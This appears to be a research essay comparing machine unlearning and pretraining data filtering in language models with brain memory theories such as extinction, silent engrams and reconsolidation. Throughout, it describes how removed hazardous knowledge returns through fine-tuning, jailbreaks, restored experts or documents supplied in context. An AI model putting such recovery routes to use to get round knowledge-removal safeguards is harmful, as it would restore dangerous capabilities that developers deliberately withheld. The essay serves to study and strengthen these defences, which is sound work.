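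Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was in those experts. The gain probably overstates how much was there, because adding or removing the same experts before RMU changed the score by only 18.9 points. RMU had altered experts in three early layers, and the restored experts may let hazardous text bypass that damage, so that the model can use knowledge that had remained in later layers.

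The new experts do matter, though. When Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, its biology score hardly changed, averaging 78.9 percent compared with 79.4 before. They also tested versions of the training method with parts left out, measuring the score after deleting the new experts but before applying RMU. The score was 64.3 percent with the full method, 65.9 when the router could choose the new experts on general text, 70.2 without the routing losses, and 68.4 with gradient masking alone. These differences are modest, and each result seems to come from a single run.

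### Useful knowledge that goes too

The REX model also lost legitimate biology knowledge. On the ten MMLU subjects closest to the target, such as anatomy and medicine, Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9 to 66.9 percent, and fine-tuning raised it only to 72.8. On all other subjects, its score fell from 81.7 to 79.0 percent. In Intern-S2, RMU alone left the score on the neighbouring subjects at 85.8 percent, while deletion followed by RMU lowered it to 68.2. The lasting part of the removal seems to also remove much of the knowledge in related subjects.

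Filtering can do less damage to related knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing medical tokens brought scores on medical exams close to chance and only slightly reduced performance in general biology. But medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, which probably makes it easier to filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) doubts that filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity, because both require knowledge of the same weaknesses. Roland and colleagues concede that no way of dividing up a model will help when the wanted and unwanted abilities overlap that much.

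The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering is more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts because only a few documents contain them. A tendency such as writing abusive text requires no special facts, and a model can learn it from almost any part of its training data.

### Knowledge supplied from outside

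A model can use knowledge in its context window even if that knowledge was left out of its weights. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the biology forget set. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the context. In terms of the brain theory, filtering kept the facts out of the slow component but left the fast one working normally. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness.

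Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together. This weakness may matter less for documents that are easy to find, since a person could read them without the model. It can be useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can give trusted users access to a database of sensitive documents and withhold it from everyone else.

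*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences because a user can't reactivate an ability the model never had. But a user with enough hazardous text can still teach the model that ability. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers later fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. No unfiltered version of Evo 2 exists for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the filtering's protection the fine-tuning removed.

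## Where the comparison with brain memory holds and where it fails

Keeping facts out of a model's weights works better than removing them later. Complementary learning systems theory predicts this, but so does almost any theory of memory. A harder test of the comparison is to check each of the theory's claims against an ordinary transformer, then ask whether some other finding about memory describes unlearning better.

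### The theory's claims one by one

The table compares the main parts of the theory, as Kumaran and colleagues set them out, with a standard transformer.

| In the brain, according to the theory | In a standard transformer | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The neocortex learns in small steps from mixed experience | Pretraining makes small changes on shuffled text | Good |
| Related knowledge uses overlapping connections | Most weights serve many facts | Good |
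| New memories are easier to lose than old ones | Edits and late facts tend to fade first | Partial |
| The hippocampus stores single events in its own connections | The context window holds new items but changes no weights | Poor |
| The two systems learn at different rates | One optimizer trains attention and MLP layers alike | Poor |
| The hippocampus replays events to the neocortex | A trainer has to mix in old text | None |
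| Memories change during rest and sleep | Weights stay the same between training runs | None |

The good fit in the top two rows is less impressive because McClelland and colleagues based their account of the neocortex on artificial networks that learn by gradual error correction, and transformers are later networks of the same kind.

The third row fits only partly because the causes of fragility differ. A new memory is fragile in the brain because the neocortex hasn't learned it yet, while an edit is fragile even though it is already in the model's weights. Kumaran and colleagues count consolidation as complete when an animal can recall a memory without its hippocampus. The equivalent test for a language model is whether it can still recall the fact after the context window is cleared. An edit made a minute ago would pass that test, even if the next round of fine-tuning erased it.

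Replay in the brain protects old knowledge, but in the updated theory it can also favour rewarding or surprising events, so the neocortex doesn't simply reflect how often things happen. A language model can't select its own training data in this way. Its developer chooses the training mix, including any retain set used to protect old knowledge.

### Which memories leave the hippocampus

The lack of a separate fast store matters more if the brain keeps some memories in its own fast store permanently, and researchers disagree about whether it does. On the standard view, summarized in *A Computational Model of Systems Memory Reconsolidation* (Helfer and Shultz, 2019), the neocortex gradually takes over from the hippocampus. Most studies of fear memory in rodents find that damage to the hippocampus no longer impairs a memory once it is three to four weeks old. But some studies find no such change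 with age, and Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that the details of an event can depend on the hippocampal region for as long as they are remembered.

A newer theory holds that memories move to the neocortex only where this helps generalization. When the neocortex learns from a few noisy events, a little replay helps it find the pattern they share, but more replay makes it memorize the noise and predict new events less accurately. The brain should therefore stop replaying events early when experience is unpredictable. Facts that fit a pattern would move to the neocortex, while arbitrary details would stay in the hippocampus. This would explain why many patients with hippocampal damage remember old public events and famous faces but not episodes from their own lives.

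An ordinary transformer doesn't divide its knowledge this way. If a phone number appears often enough in the training text, it ends up in the same weights as the rules of grammar. Hazardous knowledge includes many arbitrary details, which, on the newer theory, a brain would store separately. A language model stores them separately only if a developer has set it up that way, for example with removable experts.

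### Amnesia without a separate store

Lost memories can also return in a learner with only one store. McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) modelled this in *Amnesia and Distributed Memory*, nine years before the theory of two learning systems. They drew on studies of electroconvulsive therapy. After treatment, patients remembered recent events worse than events from a few years earlier, and their memory recovered over several months.

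This seems to suggest that recent memories have a store of their own. In McClelland and Rumelhart's model, however, old and new memories share the same connections. Each experience adds receptors, and each receptor has three sites. A receptor works only when something holds all three sites in place. At first this is a hypothetical chemical from the hippocampus, which they called gamma. Over months and years, the sites become fixed one at a time and no longer need gamma. If $p$ is the probability that gamma is holding an unfixed site, and $u$ is the number of unfixed sites, then

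$$P(\text{receptor works}) = p^{u}$$

Normally $p$ is 0.5. In the simulated amnesia, gamma falls to a ninth of its usual level and $p$ falls to 0.1. These figures follow from the model's settings:

| Fixed sites | Works normally | Works in amnesia | Chance of loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.0008% |

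Amnesia therefore suppresses young memories but not old ones. When gamma returns, a partly fixed memory works again without relearning. In the simulations, memories at least a year old recovered almost fully, even after a year of amnesia, while a memory formed on the day the amnesia began was mostly gone within a month. The sites become fixed too slowly to explain differences in forgetting over hours and days, so McClelland and Rumelhart suggest adding a faster stage.

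This resembles an MLP layer after unlearning, where a small coefficient can silence a value vector that is still intact. The model also fits Deeb and Roger's finding that, with two of three methods, recently learned birth years were easier to remove than facts from pretraining. But gamma affects all memories of the same age equally, whereas unlearning targets a subject. A lack of gamma also can't silence fully fixed memories, whereas RMU easily suppresses facts from pretraining. Finally, the sites become fixed with time, but time alone doesn't change a language model.

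The same chapter has better evidence for a slow component. Neal Cohen asked amnesic patients and a comparison group to move a lever to a stop and later repeat the movement. After a delay, the patients were much less accurate than the comparison group. But when he asked for the average of all the movements so far, they did about as well. In one part of the experiment, the patients gave 41.3 degrees and the comparison group gave 42.6. McClelland and Rumelhart got a similar result by lowering the learning rate of a small network. It responded weakly to the latest pattern, but after a few trials it responded to what the patterns had in common at least as well as it did with the original learning rate.

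### Extinction and the return of fear

Experiments on fear offer a closer parallel to unlearning. A rat that hears a tone before each of several shocks learns to freeze at the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction.

The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of such learning, treats extinction as unlearning. For a single tone, the strength $V$ of the association changes on each trial by

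$$\Delta V = \alpha(\lambda - V)$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and $\lambda$ is 1 if a shock follows and 0 if it doesn't. With $\alpha = 0.5$, extinction takes $V$ from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, and on toward zero, until almost nothing of the original association is left. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers now widely agree that this is wrong.

Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues (2006), in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, describe four ways in which the fear comes back. Three have a rough equivalent in unlearned models:

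| Effect | What the experimenter does | Nearest equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | Plays the tone in a different chamber | Asking in another format, or a jailbreak |
| Reinstatement | Gives shocks without the tone | Fine-tuning on related text without the answers |
| Rapid reacquisition | Pairs tone and shock again | Fine-tuning on the forgotten facts |
| Spontaneous recovery | Waits | None |

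Bouton and colleagues conclude that extinction mostly adds a new memory alongside the original, and that context determines which one guides behaviour. Qian and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning installs an inhibitor is much the same idea. Extinction may also erase some of the original learning, since renewed fear is weaker than the fear of animals that never went through extinction.

Unlearning researchers could copy a control that Bouton used in 1984. He compared a partly extinguished tone with a tone that produced the same low level of fear after weak training and no extinction. Shocks in the test chamber raised fear of the extinguished tone but not of the other one. The equivalent control would be a model that had learned the facts so weakly that it scored no better than the unlearned model. If benign relearning raised only the unlearned model's score, a general boost to weak answers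 couldn't explain the recovery.

Bouton and colleagues also found that reacquisition was slower when extinction had included a few trials in which the usual outcome still followed the signal. Defences such as TAR and MUDMAN do something similar by simulating relearning attacks during unlearning, but their mixed results suggest that the parallel is only approximate.

Spontaneous recovery is the clearest mismatch. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes rats whose fear grew with the time since extinction, over delays of up to 14 days, and models this with inhibition that decays by itself. An unlearned language model's weights do not change while it is stored.

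The different forms of return may also have different causes. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* notes that damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, can abolish reinstatement but not renewal, while damage to the hippocampus can abolish renewal but not reinstatement. If the forms of return in language models also have different causes, a defence that stops jailbreaks may do nothing against fine-tuning.

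Researchers haven't settled whether extinction can ever erase a memory. In *Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction*, fear returned 21 days after ordinary extinction, but not when extinction had closely followed the original learning. This resembles the case of recently learned birth years, which unlearning seems to remove. But other laboratories have found the opposite. In *Orexin A Differentially Influences the Extinction Retention of Recent and Remote Fear*, both recent and older fears returned in people.

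Extinction is a better guide than complementary learning systems theory to what happens after unlearning. If unlearning resembles extinction, suppressed knowledge should return after a change of context or a brief reminder, and it does in both cases. Complementary learning systems theory mainly helps explain why the original knowledge was durable.

### Silent engrams

An engram is the physical trace of a memory. Neuroscientists can label the cells that are active while a mouse learns something, then switch those cells on later with light. In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues taught mice to fear a chamber and gave them a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The mice later seemed to have forgotten the fear, but they froze when light switched on the labelled cells. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* defines such a trace as a silent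 engram, which artificial stimulation can retrieve but natural cues can't.

Ordinary forgetting can also leave silent engrams. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, mice learned a fear from shocks at 17 days old. Mice normally forget fears learned at that age. At 63 days, the experimenters put them in a different chamber and turned a light aimed at the labelled cells on and off every three minutes. The mice froze more while the light was on. Mice that had never received shocks didn't freeze, though they had just as many labelled cells.

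The mouse experiments resemble those in which Hong and colleagues restored an unlearned model's coefficients, but the mouse experiments are better evidence that a memory has survived. The light switches on cells in the mouse's own brain, so the fear has to come from connections that are still there. Activations copied from the original model, by contrast, may already contain the answer.

Researchers disagree about what causes the amnesia. Ryan and Tonegawa think that the drug prevents the physical changes that would let natural cues reach the memory. Gisquet-Verrier and Riccio (2016), in *Rehebbilitating Memory*, argue against this because reminders or another dose of the same drug can also reverse the amnesia. The drug may have become part of the context in which the mice formed the memory, which would make the result more like renewal.

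The knowledge in many unlearned models is much like a silent engram, because it is present but ordinary prompts don't retrieve it. The comparison fits less well for how the knowledge became inaccessible. The drug Ryan and Tonegawa used interfered with a new memory just after it formed, whereas unlearning retrains a model that learned the facts during pretraining. Developers also can't tell from the comparison which kinds of training will bring the knowledge back.

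### Reconsolidation

Recalling a memory can make it vulnerable again. Helfer and Shultz describe a 2000 experiment in which Karim Nader and colleagues reminded rats of an established fear, then put a drug that blocks protein production into the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The drug disrupted the memory if they gave it straight after the reminder, but not six hours later. A recalled memory becomes stable again through a process called reconsolidation. This process can involve the hippocampus even when the memory no longer seemed to depend on that region. In 2002 Jacek Debiec and colleagues found that damaging the hippocampus right after a reminder wiped out a 45-day-old fear, but damaging it two days later or without a reminder did not.

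Answering a question doesn't change a language model's weights, so recall alone can't make its knowledge vulnerable. The comparison with brain memory partly holds during training, because unlearning can change a value vector only when the text activates it. This is why MUDMAN reactivates dormant knowledge before trying to remove it.

Researchers could test the parallel with reconsolidation in a small experiment. They would briefly retrain an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, then unlearn everything again. A second model would get the same amount of extra unlearning without the retraining. If the first model better resisted later attempts to recover the facts, reconsolidation would have provided a useful prediction about unlearning.

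Even then, the result might not show that the reminder helped to erase anything. Animal researchers face the same problem. Extinction after a reminder sometimes prevents fear from returning, but Cahill and Milton (2019), in *Neurochemical and molecular mechanisms underlying the retrieval-extinction effect*, consider it unresolved whether this procedure changes the original memory or only strengthens the extinction memory.

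### Deliberate suppression of recall

People can also make a memory harder to recall by repeatedly refusing to think of it. In the Think/No-Think procedure, they learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and try to keep the second out of mind. Later they recall those second words less well. NPO similarly presents a prompt repeatedly and makes the answer less probable.

Xu and Strohmer (2025) cite this research as support for the method in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, which "blurs" unwanted information while reinforcing the rest. To blur it, they add a penalty to the training loss:

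$$\lambda\, I(S'; Z)$$

When the aim is to remove individual records, $S'$ is the part of the model's behaviour that an auditor examines, and $Z$ indicates whether the data came from the retain set alone or from the retain and forget sets together. The penalty is zero when $S'$ contains no information about $Z$. An auditor can check this without training a comparison model from scratch.

Xu and Strohmer's criterion tests for suppression, as the comparison with human recall would suggest. Like Deeb and Roger's criterion, it requires a mutual information to be zero, but theirs applies to the weights. A model could pass Xu and Strohmer's test and still relearn the records quickly. Recall suppression therefore describes the unlearning procedure well, but extinction better describes how the knowledge returns.

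### Memory terms in recent AI research

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for memory traces in neural networks in *AI Engram*. They take four criteria from neuroscience. The trace must be specific to its subject and reproduce the network's internal activity on that subject. Adding it must be enough to produce the knowledge, and removing it must take the knowledge away. From these they derive a formula for the trace in a weight matrix $W$:

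$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$$

$\Sigma^+$ measures how strongly the target text uses each direction in the layer's input, $\Sigma^-$ does the same for other text, and $\dagger$ is a form of matrix inverse that ignores unused directions. If the target text contributes 9 units of activity along one direction and other text contributes 1, then 90 percent of the weight along that direction belongs to the trace. To unlearn the subject, Kwon and colleagues subtract some or all of $W^+$ from $W$.

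They tried this on TOFU's invented authors with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On a measure of exact memorization, where 0 matches a model never trained on the forgotten authors and 1 matches the original model, their method scored 0.03 and the best competing method scored 0.09. The calculation took about two minutes. However, on an overall score that also covers usefulness and privacy, their method scored 0.82 and NPO scored 0.94.

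The biological criteria led to a useful formula, but Kwon and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the same result follows from the geometry of the weights, without the biology. The removal criterion has another weakness. It is based on experiments, described in *Engram neurons*, in which silencing the labelled cells blocks recall, but silent engrams show that recall can fail while a memory survives. Meeting the four criteria therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge won't come back after further training.

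Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) borrow different terms in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, which studies models that generate images from text. They start with a few pictures of an erased concept, blend them to create more, and train a low-rank adapter on the result. Their recovery score is the share of the lost ability that returns:

$$\mathrm{KRS} = \frac{\text{after relearning} - \text{unlearned}}{\text{original} - \text{unlearned}}$$

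They call forgetting "short-term" if the concept comes back easily and "long-term" if it doesn't. The table gives scores for six unlearning methods applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the labels they assigned for nudity.

| Unlearning method | Label | Nudity recovered | Parachutes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Short-term | 60% | 81% |
| SPM | Short-term | 58% | 65% |
| SalUn | Long-term | 8% | 85% |
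| ED | Long-term | 7% | 52% |
| AdvUnlearn | Long-term | 18% | 4% |
| SH | Long-term | 0% | 0% |

A method's label for nudity is a poor predictor of how well parachutes recover. SalUn is labelled long-term, but parachutes came back more completely after SalUn than after either short-term method. Polowczyk and colleagues say that the label applies to a combination of concept and model, but they assign it after seeing how well the concept recovers, so it can't predict much.

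Some of the resistance to relearning also reflects damage to the model. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the original model scored 17, the ED model 233 and the SH model 129. AdvUnlearn is more interesting because it resisted relearning with little loss of image quality, scoring 19.

One of their experiments does suggest that the erased knowledge survived. Relearning from pictures of nude men also brought back the model's knowledge of nude women, and vice versa. But a model that had never learned the concept might generalize in the same way, so this test too needs such a model as a baseline.

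Polowczyk and colleagues also try to trace pictures of the erased concept back through the unlearned model to see whether it can still reconstruct them. If that test, done before any relearning, correctly predicted recovery for new methods and concepts, their terms could be used to predict recovery as well as describe it afterward.

### The four mappings

A purpose-built memory fits complementary learning systems theory best, but only because its designers gave it a fast store. Its performance can show whether the theory is useful for engineering, but it isn't evidence about where an ordinary transformer stores knowledge.

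In ordinary models, the context window is the closest match to a fast component. It holds an item after one reading, and attention can retrieve the item from a partial cue. But nothing moves from the window into the weights, so consolidation is missing. The comparison correctly implies that lasting removal of knowledge has to change the weights, but it can't explain why some changes to the weights last and others don't.

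The division between attention and MLP layers is the weakest of the four as a difference in speed. It is more plausible that MLP layers hold most durable facts, though Kwon and colleagues found their traces concentrated in attention's query and key matrices and in the MLP gate matrices. Changing only these three types gave an overall score of 0.82, as good as changing every type, while changing only the other types gave 0.24. These three mostly control what a layer responds to, so they may be where recall is easiest to interrupt rather than where the facts are. The result also conflicts with the MUDMAN experiments, in which changes to the query and key matrices did too much general damage.

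The most useful mapping for unlearning treats recent changes as fast and pretrained weights as slow. It correctly predicts that knowledge from pretraining often returns and that recently learned facts are easier to remove. It works less well for edits, since fine-tuning can erase the new answer without restoring the old one. Kwon and colleagues' results also suggest that recent facts are hard to separate from the rest of the weights. Their Llama model had learned about the invented authors only in fine-tuning, so the change made by fine-tuning was the natural place to look for the trace. But when they applied their formula to that change instead of the full weights, the overall score fell from 0.82 to 0.45. This is only weak evidence against the mapping, because they attribute the drop to errors that build up as a change in one layer alters the input to the next.
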